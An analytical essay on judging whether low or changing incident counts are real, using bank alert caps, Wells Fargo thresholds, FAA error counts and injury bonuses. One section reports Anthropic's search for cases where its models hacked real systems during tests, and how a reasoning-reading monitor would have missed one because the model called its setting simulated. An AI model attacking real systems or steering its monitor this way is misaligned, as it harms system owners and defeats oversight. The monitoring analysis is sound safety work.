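From 2007 the bank ran below-threshold tests on the rules. According to FinCEN, staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of 50% of the transactions they tested over the previous year had led to a report. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York gives averages between 30% and 80%. Even at 30%, the caps were hiding a lot of suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds so that investigators would see more of it, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead.

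Managers had understood the problem for years. In a December 2009 memo, the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme told the chief compliance officer that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead the bank to review more alerts. The officer also wrote that staff were already "stretched dangerously thin". FinCEN concluded that the bank ended the tests because they showed it was failing to deal with an ongoing problem.

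The bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people. In 2012 it had more than $340 billion in assets and about 30 investigators. By 2007, an employee had noted that the number of alerts investigators worked depended increasingly on staffing alone. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, warned several times that fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff would get the bank into trouble.

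People who might have lifted the caps got misleading accounts of them. When new officials took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors told them that the OCC knew about the monitoring practices and had at least tacitly approved them. In 2013 employees listed the caps among the programme's weaknesses in slides for the chief executive, but the senior executive who oversaw the programme removed the references.

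The bank's monitoring had other gaps besides the caps. In June 2013, the bank examined its monitoring of wire transfers and found that the software had flagged more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and that staff had reviewed fewer than 100. The software also didn't cover people who were not the bank's customers, although they accounted for about half of the 1.1 million Western Union transfers the bank handled in 2012. Branch staff filled in forms about transfers that worried them, but the anti-money-laundering department didn't investigate any of the forms until June 2013.

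An independent review of the software should have caught some of this, but the employee who managed the software wrote the review himself and had a colleague sign it. He told the colleague that an outside reviewer would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that the colleague would be good enough until someone forced the bank to pay for one.

In 2014 the bank's chief risk officer brought in outside lawyers in response to questions from the OCC, and the bank began to lift the alert caps. It later re-examined several six-month periods, which produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports on about $719 million of transactions. The caps accounted for 1,528 of those reports. The number of missing reports must be higher, because the caps had been in force for much longer than the periods the bank re-examined.

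Only about 9% of the new alerts led to a report, far below the 50% in the bank's own tests. The two figures are consistent because the tests sampled transactions just under the limits, where suspicious activity should be most common, while the later review included transactions much further below them and also covered other gaps. So it would be a mistake to apply the result of a below-threshold test to everything the software ignored.

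A bank could also fairly argue that each additional alert is less likely to lead to a report. A consultant estimated that U.S. Bank would have filed 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had capped the scoring tool at 1,000 alerts a month instead of 500. The higher cap would have produced up to 16,500 more alerts, so perhaps one in 30 would have led to a report. That low yield might justify some threshold, but it doesn't justify a cap that stays the same when suspicious activity grows, or cancelling a test in which half the cases were reportable.

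FinCEN fined the bank $185 million and the OCC added $75 million. The bank's parent company admitted to the failures and agreed to forfeit $528 million, and in return prosecutors deferred the criminal charges. These sums overlap, and Bethencourt's *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures* puts the total at more than $613 million. Orrick's *Former Bank Executive Assessed $450,000 Penalty for Failure to Prevent Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) reports that FinCEN also penalised Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, in March 2020. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and FinCEN found that he had not done enough about it.

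This is only partly a case of gaming. FinCEN and the prosecutors attribute the caps to cost and capacity, and they don't describe any reward for filing fewer reports. The first cap came from a vendor's recommendation, so it probably began as an ordinary configuration choice. But by April 2012, managers knew what the caps were hiding, and they ended the test but kept the caps. This reduced the number of failures they knew about without reducing the actual number, which is what gaming does to a deviation count. To check for this, an auditor can divide the number of alerts reviewed by the number of reviewers for each of the past several years. If the ratio barely changes while the business grows, staffing probably limits how much the organisation finds.

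### The top 0.01% at Wells Fargo

Managers at Wells Fargo had stronger personal reasons not to look. The bank has admitted that excessive sales goals led employees to open millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts between 2002 and 2016. In a practice known as simulated funding, employees moved a customer's money into a new account without permission so that the account looked genuine.

According to charges that the OCC brought against former executives in 2020, about 30,000 employees a month showed warning signs of simulated funding. From July 2014, the bank's monitoring team referred only the top 0.01% of them for investigation, or about three people a month. In April 2015, it raised the share to 0.05%, or about 15 to 18 people. A warning sign doesn't prove misconduct, but the bank couldn't know how many of the others were innocent without investigating at least a sample of them.

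According to the charges, Wells Fargo also paused this monitoring between December 2013 and July 2014 to limit the number of people it had to dismiss. The first round had led to about 35 dismissals, and some of the dismissed employees had talked to the *Los Angeles Times*. If this is true, Wells Fargo came closer to gaming than U.S. Bank did, because its managers stopped looking in order to avoid the consequences of what they would find.

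The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), in the case against the retail bank's former risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, compares the monitoring's results with an outside estimate. Consultants identified about 1 million accounts with possible simulated funding. The monitoring had picked out roughly 700 employees, who the OCC estimated had opened about 24,500 such accounts, or 2.5% of the total. Both numbers are uncertain, since the consultants included every account they couldn't rule out, but that can't explain much of so large a gap.

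A May 2015 memo to the board's risk committee stated that only a small percentage of employees had engaged in "outlier behavior". According to the charges, the memo didn't explain that "outlier" meant someone above these thresholds. The bank had chosen thresholds that only a tiny percentage of employees could exceed, so the reported percentage would have been small however common the misconduct was.

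The thresholds did not come up when OCC examiners visited in 2015 either. Russ Anderson said the examiners never asked about them and that she had discussed thresholds with the agency in 2013. The OCC replied that its examiners had asked how the bank detected simulated funding, and that this should have been enough. It's safer to ask directly for the threshold, the dates it changed, and the number of cases just below it.

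Russ Anderson also argued that misconduct fell between 2013 and 2016. The OCC rejected this, citing in part a July 2016 bank presentation that showed cases from monitoring had risen 121% from the previous year. But the wider threshold had taken effect only in April 2015, raising the number of employees identified from about 4 a month to about 18. If the presentation compared the first halves of the two years, the new threshold alone would have produced a rise of about 64%. Customers' complaints were better evidence for the OCC, because they rose from 2014 into 2015 and did not depend on the threshold.

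No appeals court ruled on the findings against Russ Anderson. The OCC had ordered her to pay $10 million, but they settled before oral argument, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2025). She paid no fine, though Banking Dive reports that the OCC restricted her from working in banking and maintains that its actions were warranted. The plea agreement of Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, gives firmer support for the account of the thresholds. Tolstedt failed to disclose to the OCC that the bank investigated only a very small percentage of the employees it flagged, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California's *Former Wells Fargo Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty to Obstructing Bank Examination*.

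### When officials stop producing the reading

One remedy is to stop the people being judged from controlling the measurements. China did this by automating its air-quality monitors. Local officials had controlled the readings for years and had reasons to want them low. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and after each city switched. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

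The air can't have become a third dirtier on the day each city changed its equipment, so the earlier readings must have been too low. Poor instruments, rather than falsification, may explain some of the gap. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the switch, so people had relied on the old figures either way.

Automation helps only if the people being judged can't adjust it. U.S. Bank's software raised its alerts automatically too, but managers chose the caps.

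### The incident that Anthropic's first scan missed

Anthropic looked for cases of its models hacking real systems during tests only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, the attack on Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July, two days after that disclosure. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found the first three incidents within a day. The earliest dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the tests had noticed that the test environment was open to the internet.

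Anthropic had never done much of this monitoring and does not appear to have cut it back. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally ran automated checks on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Its count of such incidents was zero before July and rose because people looked for them, just as the count at Dallas rose when supervisors had to replay the radar data.

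A figure like 141,006 runs doesn't show what the search left out. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully explained which periods, models and types of test the runs covered, or confirmed that the three incidents were the only ones. He also asked whether anyone had kept network logs of the tests and whose job it was to review them.

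The scan had missed the fourth incident. Anthropic later explained that the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of tests with internet access. Staff found these tests in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that was going to investigate the incidents. A closer reading of the original 141,006 runs would not have helped, because they did not include the overlooked tests.

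Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first searched these for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. The company's model Claude reviewed all the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

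This covers three of the four figures a reader needs: the volume monitored, the alerts raised and the alerts reviewed. The fourth, the number of incidents missed, is harder to estimate. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but by the formula for clean samples, a search that finds four out of four could still miss up to 53% of incidents. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so they were easier to find than unfamiliar ones would be.

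Randomly sampling transcripts below the threshold would not help much here. If five more incidents were among the 472 million transcripts that the first stage passed over, a sample of a million would almost certainly contain none of them. A better test would be to plant transcripts of varied, simulated incidents among those being searched and count how many the search catches.

Anthropic did something similar when it ran its newer monitors on known incidents. The monitors that can block a model's actions as it works caught the behaviour reliably. Those that read the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to find that no real harm was occurring. Supervisors at Dallas had made a similar mistake when they took controllers at their word. A monitor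 for AI models needs evidence that the model didn't write, such as the network logs that Casar asked about.

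## Judging whether a low count or a change in it is real

Some of the fall in a count may remain unexplained after a reader has allowed for changes in labels, units, informal handling and monitoring. The reader should work out how much the count would vary by chance before crediting anyone with the remaining fall.

### From 9 deviations to 4

Suppose a bank branch logs 9 deviations in the first half of the year and 4 in the second. The manager says a new checklist has cut deviations by more than half. If the checklist did nothing and the branch was equally busy throughout, each of the 13 deviations was as likely to fall in one half as in the other, like the toss of a coin. Thirteen tosses can come out in 2¹³ = 8,192 equally likely ways. The second half gets 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 deviations in this many of them:

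**1 + 13 + 78 + 286 + 715 = 1,093**

The probability of four or fewer is therefore 1,093 ÷ 8,192, or about 0.13. A rise from 4 to 9 would have been just as surprising, so this probability is usually doubled, to about 0.27. A branch with 13 deviations and no change in conduct would show a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

The same calculation for other pairs of equal periods gives:

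| First period | Second period | Two-sided probability if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 36 | 16 | 0.01 |
| 42 | 21 | 0.01 |

The first and fourth rows show the same percentage fall, but chance is a much poorer explanation for the fall in the row with larger counts. A branch with few deviations can get larger counts by comparing longer periods.

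The manager may still be right that the checklist worked, but we can't tell from these two counts. By the Wilson formula used for Dallas, 4 out of 13 is consistent with anything from an 85% fall in the underlying rate to a 36% rise. Even if the checklist had halved the average from 9 to 4.5, the two counts would differ enough to pass the usual 5% significance test only about one time in six.

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the branch did the same amount of work in both periods. If it handled half as many payments in the second period, about 4 of the 13 deviations should fall there even if the rate per payment stayed the same. The calculation also assumes that deviations happen independently. If one confused trainee made five of the first nine mistakes in a single week, it may be fairer to compare five separate causes with four, which is hardly a difference.

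Chance also affects who reaches a target. If head office pays a bonus for staying under 10 deviations per period, a branch that averages 9 will earn it about 59% of the time and one that averages 12 about 24% of the time, without either manager gaming the count or improving anything.

### How little an injury rate shows in a year

Construction firms often judge safety by the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) studied this rate using 15 years of monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten firms. For each firm, they fitted a model to past rates and tested how well it predicted later ones. They concluded that 96–98% of the variation was random. The rate had reasonable predictive power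 only with at least 100 months of data, and changes in it had no discernible association with deaths.

The study's dataset can't cover 3.26 trillion hours of work, as stated, because that would take more than 100 million full-time workers for 15 years. The journal version, *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021), repeats the figure. If it should be billions, the ten firms would have had about 109,000 full-time workers between them, which is much more plausible.

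The study's most useful results come from probability theory and don't depend on that dataset. A firm with 5 injuries in a million hours has a rate of 1.0, but the 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 2.34. A firm would need about 300 million hours, or a year of work by 150,000 full-time employees, to distinguish a rate of 1.0 from 0.9 or 1.1. The study also compares a firm that had 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, with one that had 24 in 6 million, a rate of 0.8. Yet the coin-toss calculation, adjusted for hours, again gives a probability of about 0.27.

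Even when monthly injury counts vary mostly at random, the injuries still have causes, and a firm can still prevent them. Suppose a firm averages one injury a month, and its true risk varies by about 20% from month to month. Chance would account for about 96% of the variation in its monthly count. If the firm were large enough to average 100 injuries a month, chance would account for only about 20%. The 96–98% figure therefore describes monthly counts at these ten firms and does not apply to every safety record.

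Hallowell and colleagues conclude that a company using the injury rate to evaluate performance is probably "rewarding nothing more than random variation". That seems right for most firms over a year or less. A very large employer could detect a real change if its staff kept reporting injuries the same way.

### When a count is too low to believe

To judge whether a count is too low, a reader needs to know roughly how many events to expect. Banks can estimate this for losses that exceed value-at-risk, the loss estimate that JPMorgan's London office changed when it was over its limit. Under the international standards in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, a bank that uses its own risk model compares its results on each of the past 250 trading days with a one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level. If the model is accurate, losses should exceed the estimate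 on about 1 day in 100, or 2.5 of the 250 days. Regulators call such a day an "exception", but "excess-loss day" is clearer because "exception" can also mean permission to depart from a rule.

The number of these days determines a multiplier that the supervisor applies to the bank's modelled risk when setting its capital charge, the minimum funding the bank must have to absorb losses:

| Zone | Excess-loss days in 250 | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model lands here |
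|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89% |
| Yellow (now called amber) | 5–9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% |

A bank in the red zone therefore needs a third more capital for the same modelled risk, and its supervisor may forbid it to use the model. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, a set of slides by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, shows an earlier version of the rule in which the multiplier ranged from 3 to 4, also an increase of a third.

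The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision chose three zones because no single cut-off works well. According to its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a supervisor who rejected every model with five or more excess-loss days would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 43.9% of models whose estimates hold on only 98% of days. In the yellow zone, the supervisor should therefore ask for more information before deciding.

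The rule also counts a day as an excess-loss day if the bank can't produce its profit or loss or its value-at-risk for that day. A board could treat gaps in a deviation record the same way, so that nobody benefits from losing a log.

The zones penalise only high counts. An accurate model has an 8.1% chance of producing no excess-loss days in a year, so one clean year is unremarkable. Almost none at several banks for years is far less likely. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Perignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) studied the six largest Canadian commercial banks. Accurate estimates would have led to about 74 excess-loss days over the 7,354 trading days studied, but there were only 2. If the estimates had been accurate and the days independent, the probability of so few would have been practically zero.

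The banks had kept the count low by overstating their risk. Perignon and colleagues estimated the overstatement at between 19% and 79%, depending on the bank. They attributed it to several factors, including extreme caution and allowing too little for diversification when adding up the risks of different businesses. For example, suppose two trading desks each have a value-at-risk of $10 million. If their results are unrelated and roughly follow a normal distribution, they will seldom both have a terrible day, so their combined value-at-risk is about $14 million (√(10² + 10²)). A bank that simply adds the two figures reports $20 million and will see far fewer days when losses exceed the reported figure.

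*How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?* (Wang and Deng, 2006), an earlier student project by two of the same researchers, suggested other motives. Banks may have feared that excess-loss days would alarm investors and clients or lead the regulator to punish them, even though the rules allow for some. Wang and Deng had no direct evidence of motive, and overstating risk is expensive because the capital charge rises with the estimate, so it's hard to call this gaming with any confidence. A bank that wants few excess-loss days benefits from a higher value-at-risk estimate, whereas JPMorgan benefited from a lower one because it had a limit on value-at-risk itself.

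The result also depends on the years studied and on how the banks measured losses. Wang and Deng read their figures off graphs in annual reports for 1999 to 2005. Bank of Montreal and Royal Bank of Canada looked especially cautious, since each could have cut its estimates by more than 80% and still passed the test. But in an unpublished dissertation, *Value at Risk Disclosures* (2011), Alkhub examined the same two banks from 2001 to 2010 and found that they did not overstate their risk. Those years include the financial crisis, so estimates that looked far too cautious in a calm market may have been more accurate than they seemed.

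Fees can conceal a trading loss in the measured result. If a bank loses $12 million on its positions and earns $4 million in fees, it reports a loss of $8 million for the day, which is within a value-at-risk of $10 million. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that a large share of US and international banks tested their models on results that included fees and trading during the day, and that this could lead supervisors to accept flawed models. This practice might explain part of the low count at Toronto-Dominion and Scotiabank, which reported actual trading revenue. The other four Canadian banks used hypothetical results based on the previous day's positions.

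Even a count that matches the expected number can mislead. The 15 large global banks in the slides by Begley and colleagues averaged 0.62 excess-loss days per quarter between 2002 and 2012, almost exactly the 0.63 that accurate models should produce. But a decade's average can combine years with almost no excess-loss days and a few months with many, so a reader should also look at when they happened.

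Most organisations have no formula for how many deviations to expect, but they can estimate the number from their own history, similar departments or an audit sample. If the estimate for a period is three, a department will have none about 5% of the time. A department that usually logs about ten a quarter has less than one chance in 10,000 of logging none, so a quarter with none needs an explanation.

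A count can also be suspiciously steady. If a branch averages 9 deviations a quarter, chance alone should typically move the count by about 3 (√9). Suppose the branch has a target of staying under 10 and logs 8 or 9 every quarter for two years. A run that steady should occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The manager may be holding back reports once the branch gets near 10, or someone may have limited how many cases staff examine, as with the alert caps at U.S. Bank.

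### The rise in air traffic errors

A rise in a count is as ambiguous as a fall. The FAA, whose managers at Dallas–Fort Worth had mislabelled controllers' errors, recorded 1,234 to 1,391 operational errors a year nationwide from fiscal year 2006 to 2009. In 2010 it recorded 1,887, 53% more than the year before.

The FAA had recently made two changes that should raise the count. Controllers could now report their own mistakes confidentially without punishment, and the agency was introducing software at the facilities around airports to detect when aircraft came too close to each other. According to CBS News, the FAA's administrator, Randy Babbitt, attributed the increase to better reporting and technology. The FAA also said in a statement carried by the Coeur d'Alene Press that it had expected reported errors to rise when it stopped punishing controllers for them. That was reasonable, but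 the total would also have risen if controllers had made more mistakes.

To tell the two apart, a reader needs a *reference series*, a count from a detection method that did not change, used to interpret counts from methods that did. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) used the count from en route centres, which guide aircraft at high altitude and had detected errors automatically for years. That count rose 39%, from 353 to 489, but it should have stayed about the same if new detection methods elsewhere explained the whole national rise. By the coin-toss calculation, chance would produce a gap that large about 3 times in a million.

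The Inspector General also found that officials had changed how they classified some landings. The Southern California approach facility had held a waiver (an exception, in the sense used for the bank) that let aircraft landing at the same time fly closer together than the rules normally allow. In 2010 the FAA's safety oversight office revoked the waiver as unsafe and reclassified 147 landings as errors, which accounts for 23% of the national increase. The landings may well have been dangerous, but this part of the increase came from the reclassification.

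Separating out those landings gives:

| Operational errors | 2009 | 2010 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route centres | 353 | 489 | 39% |
| All other facilities | 881 | 1,398 | 59% |
| All other facilities, without the 147 landings | 881 | 1,251 | 42% |
| Whole country | 1,234 | 1,887 | 53% |

Without the reclassified landings, errors at the other facilities rose by 42%, close to the 39% rise at the en route centres. If the actual number of errors grew equally fast in both places, better detection and reporting raised the count at the other facilities by only about 2 or 3% (1.42 ÷ 1.39), and the FAA's explanation accounts for very little of the rise. Allowing for chance, the effect could be anywhere from a 13% reduction to a 21% increase.

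But errors may not have grown equally fast in both places. Aircraft near an airport turn, descend and line up for runways, so a change in procedures there might not affect errors at high altitude, and vice versa. The en route figures are good evidence that controllers at those centres made more errors, but only indirect evidence about the other facilities.

The reference series wasn't perfectly constant either. The software at the en route centres detected a fairly stable share of events, but people still classified them. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that better replay tools had made it easier to tell whether an error had occurred. The FAA had also begun to insist that controllers catch pilots' mistakes in repeating instructions back to them. If these changes affected the en route centres too, some of the 39% came from stricter classification. Controllers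 there may also have become more willing to report mistakes, although that matters less where software already detects them.

The timing also casts doubt on the FAA's explanation. The confidential programme didn't reach every facility until October 2010, just after the fiscal year ended, and the agency didn't finish installing the detection software around airports until September 2012. About half of the confidential reports described events missing from the FAA's database, so many of those events may never have entered the official count. In 2011, when every facility had the programme, the total rose only from 1,887 to 1,895.

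That flat total also depends on how events were classified. In August 2011, controllers at Charlotte allowed 157 take-offs and landings while a disabled aircraft stood partly inside the protected area around the runway. Senior officials reclassified all 157 as non-events, partly because they judged that safety had not suffered. If they had kept the original classification, the 2011 total would have been 2,052, or 9% higher than in 2010. If they had counted the disabled aircraft as one event, the choice of classification would have changed the total by only one.

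GAO, Congress's auditor, also thought that reporting changes explained some of the increase but that actual errors might have risen too. Guzzetti (2013), who had led the Inspector General's audit, testified to the Senate two months after its report and was more cautious than the report had been. In *FAA's Progress and Challenges in Advancing Safety Oversight Initiatives*, Guzzetti said the reason for the increases was "unknown", though the en route figures suggested a partly real rise. That is a fair summary for the country as a whole. If the FAA had kept its radar recordings long enough, a better test would have been to have the same reviewers classify random samples from 2009 and 2010.

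Some counts have no reference series. Guzzetti testified that reports of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife rose from 1,770 in 1990 to 9,463 in 2012, but that it was unclear whether the collisions themselves had increased. Reporting was voluntary, and a 2009 study for the FAA estimated that people reported only 39% of these collisions. If that share still held in 2012, anyone who attributes the whole rise to better reporting has to believe that people reported only about 7% of collisions in 1990. A reader can't rule that out without an estimate for 1990.

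### Whether the serious events changed too

Serious events are harder to overlook or explain away, so they can help show whether a change is real. If better detection explains a rise, most of the additional events should be minor. The FAA recorded 37 errors in its most serious grade in 2009, 43 in 2010 and 55 in 2011. The first increase could easily be due to chance (two-sided probability of about 0.6). Even the rise from 37 to 55 has a probability of about 0.08, so these figures are worrying but not conclusive.

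Errors in the two worst grades combined rose 36%, from 2.44 to 3.32 per million flights handled. This suggests that controllers weren't just reporting more trivial mistakes, unless many of the reclassified California landings fell into those grades. Because the figure is a rate, more flights can't explain the increase either.

From fiscal year 2011, the FAA instead tracked high-risk events per 1,000 losses of separation, with a goal of no more than 20. The figure that year was 24.5. If the agency had recorded 25% more losses, all of them minor, the figure would have fallen to 19.6 and met the goal, with the same number of high-risk events. A reader should therefore ask for the number of serious events and the amount of work done, as well as the share of events that were serious.

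A change of definition can distort even the counts of serious events. In January 2012 the FAA stopped using the term "operational error" and began to track "occurrences", which may include other kinds of events. From the new data, Guzzetti calculated that the most serious errors might have risen from 55 to as many as 275, but warned that the data were too limited to be sure. A fivefold rise in one year does not show that conduct changed if the definition changed in the same year.

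The table below covers changes that are too large to be due to chance after adjusting for the amount of work. "Detection" includes monitoring, reporting arrangements and the rules for labelling events.

| Count | Did detection change? | Did the severity mix change? | What to conclude or check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | No | No | Conduct probably improved. Look for a cause outside the record, such as a new payment control. |
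| Down | No | Yes, a larger share is serious | Staff may be settling minor events informally. Search emails, repair tickets and complaints. |
| Down | No | Yes, a smaller share is serious | Serious events may be getting milder labels. Audit a sample that includes records outside the count. |
| Down | Yes, it got weaker | Either way | Draw no conclusion about conduct. Test cases below the alert threshold or find a reference series. |
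| Down | Yes, it got stronger | Either way | Conduct probably improved, if an audit sample confirms the labels. |
| Up | No | No | Deviations probably increased. Check whether one cause produced many entries. |
| Up | No | Yes, a larger share is serious | Conduct probably got worse. Investigate the serious events first. |
| Up | Yes, it got stronger | Yes, a smaller share is serious | Better detection probably explains much of the rise. Confirm it with a reference series and the number of serious events. |
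| Up | Yes, it got stronger | No, or a larger share is serious | Deviations may have increased as well. Compare a reference series and have the same reviewers classify samples from both periods. |
| Up | Yes, it got weaker | Either way | Deviations probably increased by more than the count did. Restore the old detection and investigate. |

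## Choosing rewards, penalties and audits that favour honest records

Checking a distorted count can recover part of the truth, but a board or regulator can also give managers less reason to distort it. Its main decision is what to attach rewards and penalties to. For example, a bank that wants its branch managers to take deviations seriously can base their bonuses on the number of deviations in the log, on how closely the entries match what an independent reviewer finds, or on corrective work, such as replacing a payment screen that confuses clerks. It can also leave bonuses alone and use the log only to learn.

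A bonus for a low count makes every honest entry cost the manager money. A log that carries no rewards or penalties may be ignored, as JPMorgan's lists of limit breaches were. Rewarding managers for the quality of the log takes an independent reviewer's time, and if they are rewarded for corrective work, they can fake it by closing tickets. To choose among these options, a company needs to know how much a low-count bonus suppresses reporting and how much it improves conduct.

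### Bonuses for low injury counts

The most direct evidence on rewards comes from workplace injuries, because many employers reward workers for having few of them. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) estimated from a survey that 22% of US manufacturers in 2010 had a programme that rewarded workers for low rates of reported injuries. Only 14% rewarded safe behaviour, such as pointing out a hazard. Policies that might deter workers from reporting injuries were more common, with 69% of manufacturers disciplining people for unsafe practices and 56% testing for drugs or alcohol after an incident.

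Clients may add to the pressure. Among manufacturers that worked under contract, 38% of those whose clients had asked for their injury rates rewarded low rates, compared with 13% of the others. But larger manufacturers are more likely to reward low rates anyway, and clients may ask them for their rates more often.

GAO found little research on whether rewards for low injury rates suppress reporting. It reviewed 26 studies of workplace safety, of which six tested incentive programmes and two looked at reporting. Neither found an effect, but only one concerned rewards for low rates, and it relied on nurses' impressions of how often people at their workplaces reported injuries. Several of the experts GAO interviewed thought such rewards do discourage reporting, especially when an injury is easy to hide or when a whole team loses its prize if one member reports. They also said the evidence is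 thin because researchers without access to medical records can't identify workers who didn't report their injuries.

Pransky, Snyder and colleagues (1999), in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, surveyed workers at three industrial plants and interviewed managers. Fewer than 5% of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, though more than 85% had had symptoms they linked to work. Many of those symptoms were probably aches that nobody had to record, so a fairer comparison is with the 30% of workers who had lost working time or needed restricted duties. On these figures, at least five in six of that group had not reported.

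The workers feared reprisals, thought pain was a normal part of work or ageing, or had seen managers ignore earlier reports. The managers were aiming for no reported injuries, and some misunderstood what they had to record. Pransky and colleagues concluded that the incentives had an indirect but significant effect on reporting. They acknowledged that they would need a comparison with similar plants, or figures from before the incentives began, to establish this more clearly.

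A criminal case gives clearer evidence of motive. Walter Cardin was safety manager for the Shaw Group, a contractor at three nuclear sites owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government utility. According to ISHN's *Contractor falsified safety health records in order to collect bonuses*, the company's bonuses depended partly on the number and rate of injuries at each site. When an injury put a bonus at risk, Cardin classified it as not recordable, not work-related or not serious enough to require time off work.

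The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013) describes more than 80 injuries from 2004 to 2006 that Cardin failed to record properly, including broken bones and torn ligaments. The company collected over $2.5 million in bonuses that depended on how he labelled injuries. At trial Cardin denied knowing about that link, but investigators had found emails about it in his desk. Some employees testified that because of the fraud they got proper medical treatment late or not at all. A judge sentenced Cardin to 78 months in prison. The company repaid twice the bonuses in a settlement, which World Nuclear News' *Jail sentence for falsification* puts at about $6.2 million.

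One prosecution can't show how often this happens. But a board can doubt the value of such a bonus without knowing that, because at most firms the bonus largely rewards luck even if everyone reports honestly.

### Hospital waiting times in England

A board that removes all consequences may get an honest number that nobody acts on. The best evidence that consequences can produce real improvement comes from English hospitals.

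In 2000 a patient in England could wait 18 months for a planned operation. The government ordered hospitals to cut the longest wait by about three months a year, to 12 months by March 2003 and nine by March 2004. It published every hospital's performance. Senior managers who missed the targets risked dismissal, and those who did well got more freedom from central control. Scotland, which had much the same health system, kept a 12-month guarantee without these penalties.

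Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the change in long waits in England with the change in Scotland, so that anything affecting both countries equally would cancel out. For example, if the share of patients waiting over six months falls by 5 percentage points in England and rises by 1 in Scotland, the estimated effect is 6 points. The actual estimates were between 6 and 9 points, depending on the data. The policy cut the share of patients waiting over six months by about 20% from its 1997 level, the share waiting over nine months by 35% and the share waiting over a year by 60%.

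Some of this could have been a change in the records. On England's official waiting list, the recorded wait generally restarted if a patient put off an admission, so staff could shorten it without treating anyone sooner. But Propper and colleagues also used hospital discharge records, which measure the wait from the decision to admit a patient until the admission and ignore such restarts. Neither government judged hospitals on these records, and they too showed an effect, of about 6 points for waits of over six months. Allowing for differences in staffing made the estimates smaller, but they still favoured England.

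Weak penalties don't guarantee an honest record. Managers in Scotland faced much weaker pressure than those in England, but Scotland's published waiting-time figures were still misleading. Staff gave special codes to patients who had put off treatment, had low clinical priority or needed highly specialised care, and the figures left these patients out. In December 2002, 28% of the nearly 109,000 people waiting had such a code. The published figures showed almost nobody waiting more than a year, but under English rules Scotland would have missed its guarantee.

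The shorter waits do not seem to have made patients' care worse. OHE (2016), a health economics research body, cites a follow-up paper that found no fall in quality, measured by death rates and other indicators.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examined the same system and were more worried about gaming. They drew three warnings from Soviet production targets, and all three also apply to deviation counts. If head office bases next year's target on this year's count, a manager has a reason not to improve too much (the ratchet effect). If every branch has the same target, the best branches can let their performance slip to that level (the threshold effect). And managers may neglect whatever head office doesn't measure (output distortion). Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, used documents and interviews with senior officials to argue that all three effects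 occurred in British public services.

Bevan and Hood describe a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, which many practices met by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. In a shorter article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), Bevan and Hood found that reported performance improved on the main targets, but that data manipulation may have helped to meet some of them.

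Hospitals could also delay the start of the official wait. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) describes a study by Marques and colleagues of English hospital records from 2006 to 2009. Official waits fell sharply, but patients' total time in hospital care before treatment did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer on preparatory work before joining the waiting list. The discharge records used in the comparison with Scotland would not show this, because they also start at the decision to admit. Propper and colleagues studied earlier years, so the first reductions may have been entirely real. But they acknowledged that their data could not show unintended consequences.

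The policy seems to have worked where staff could not easily change the measurement, and to have led to gaming where they decided when the clock started. A patient the hospital fails to record also still needs an operation and is likely to complain, whereas many deviations leave no trace if nobody logs them. A bank could therefore set a target for payments released with one approver if its payment system records each one automatically and branch managers can't edit the record. Setting the same target for deviations that those managers have to notice and report themselves would be much riskier.

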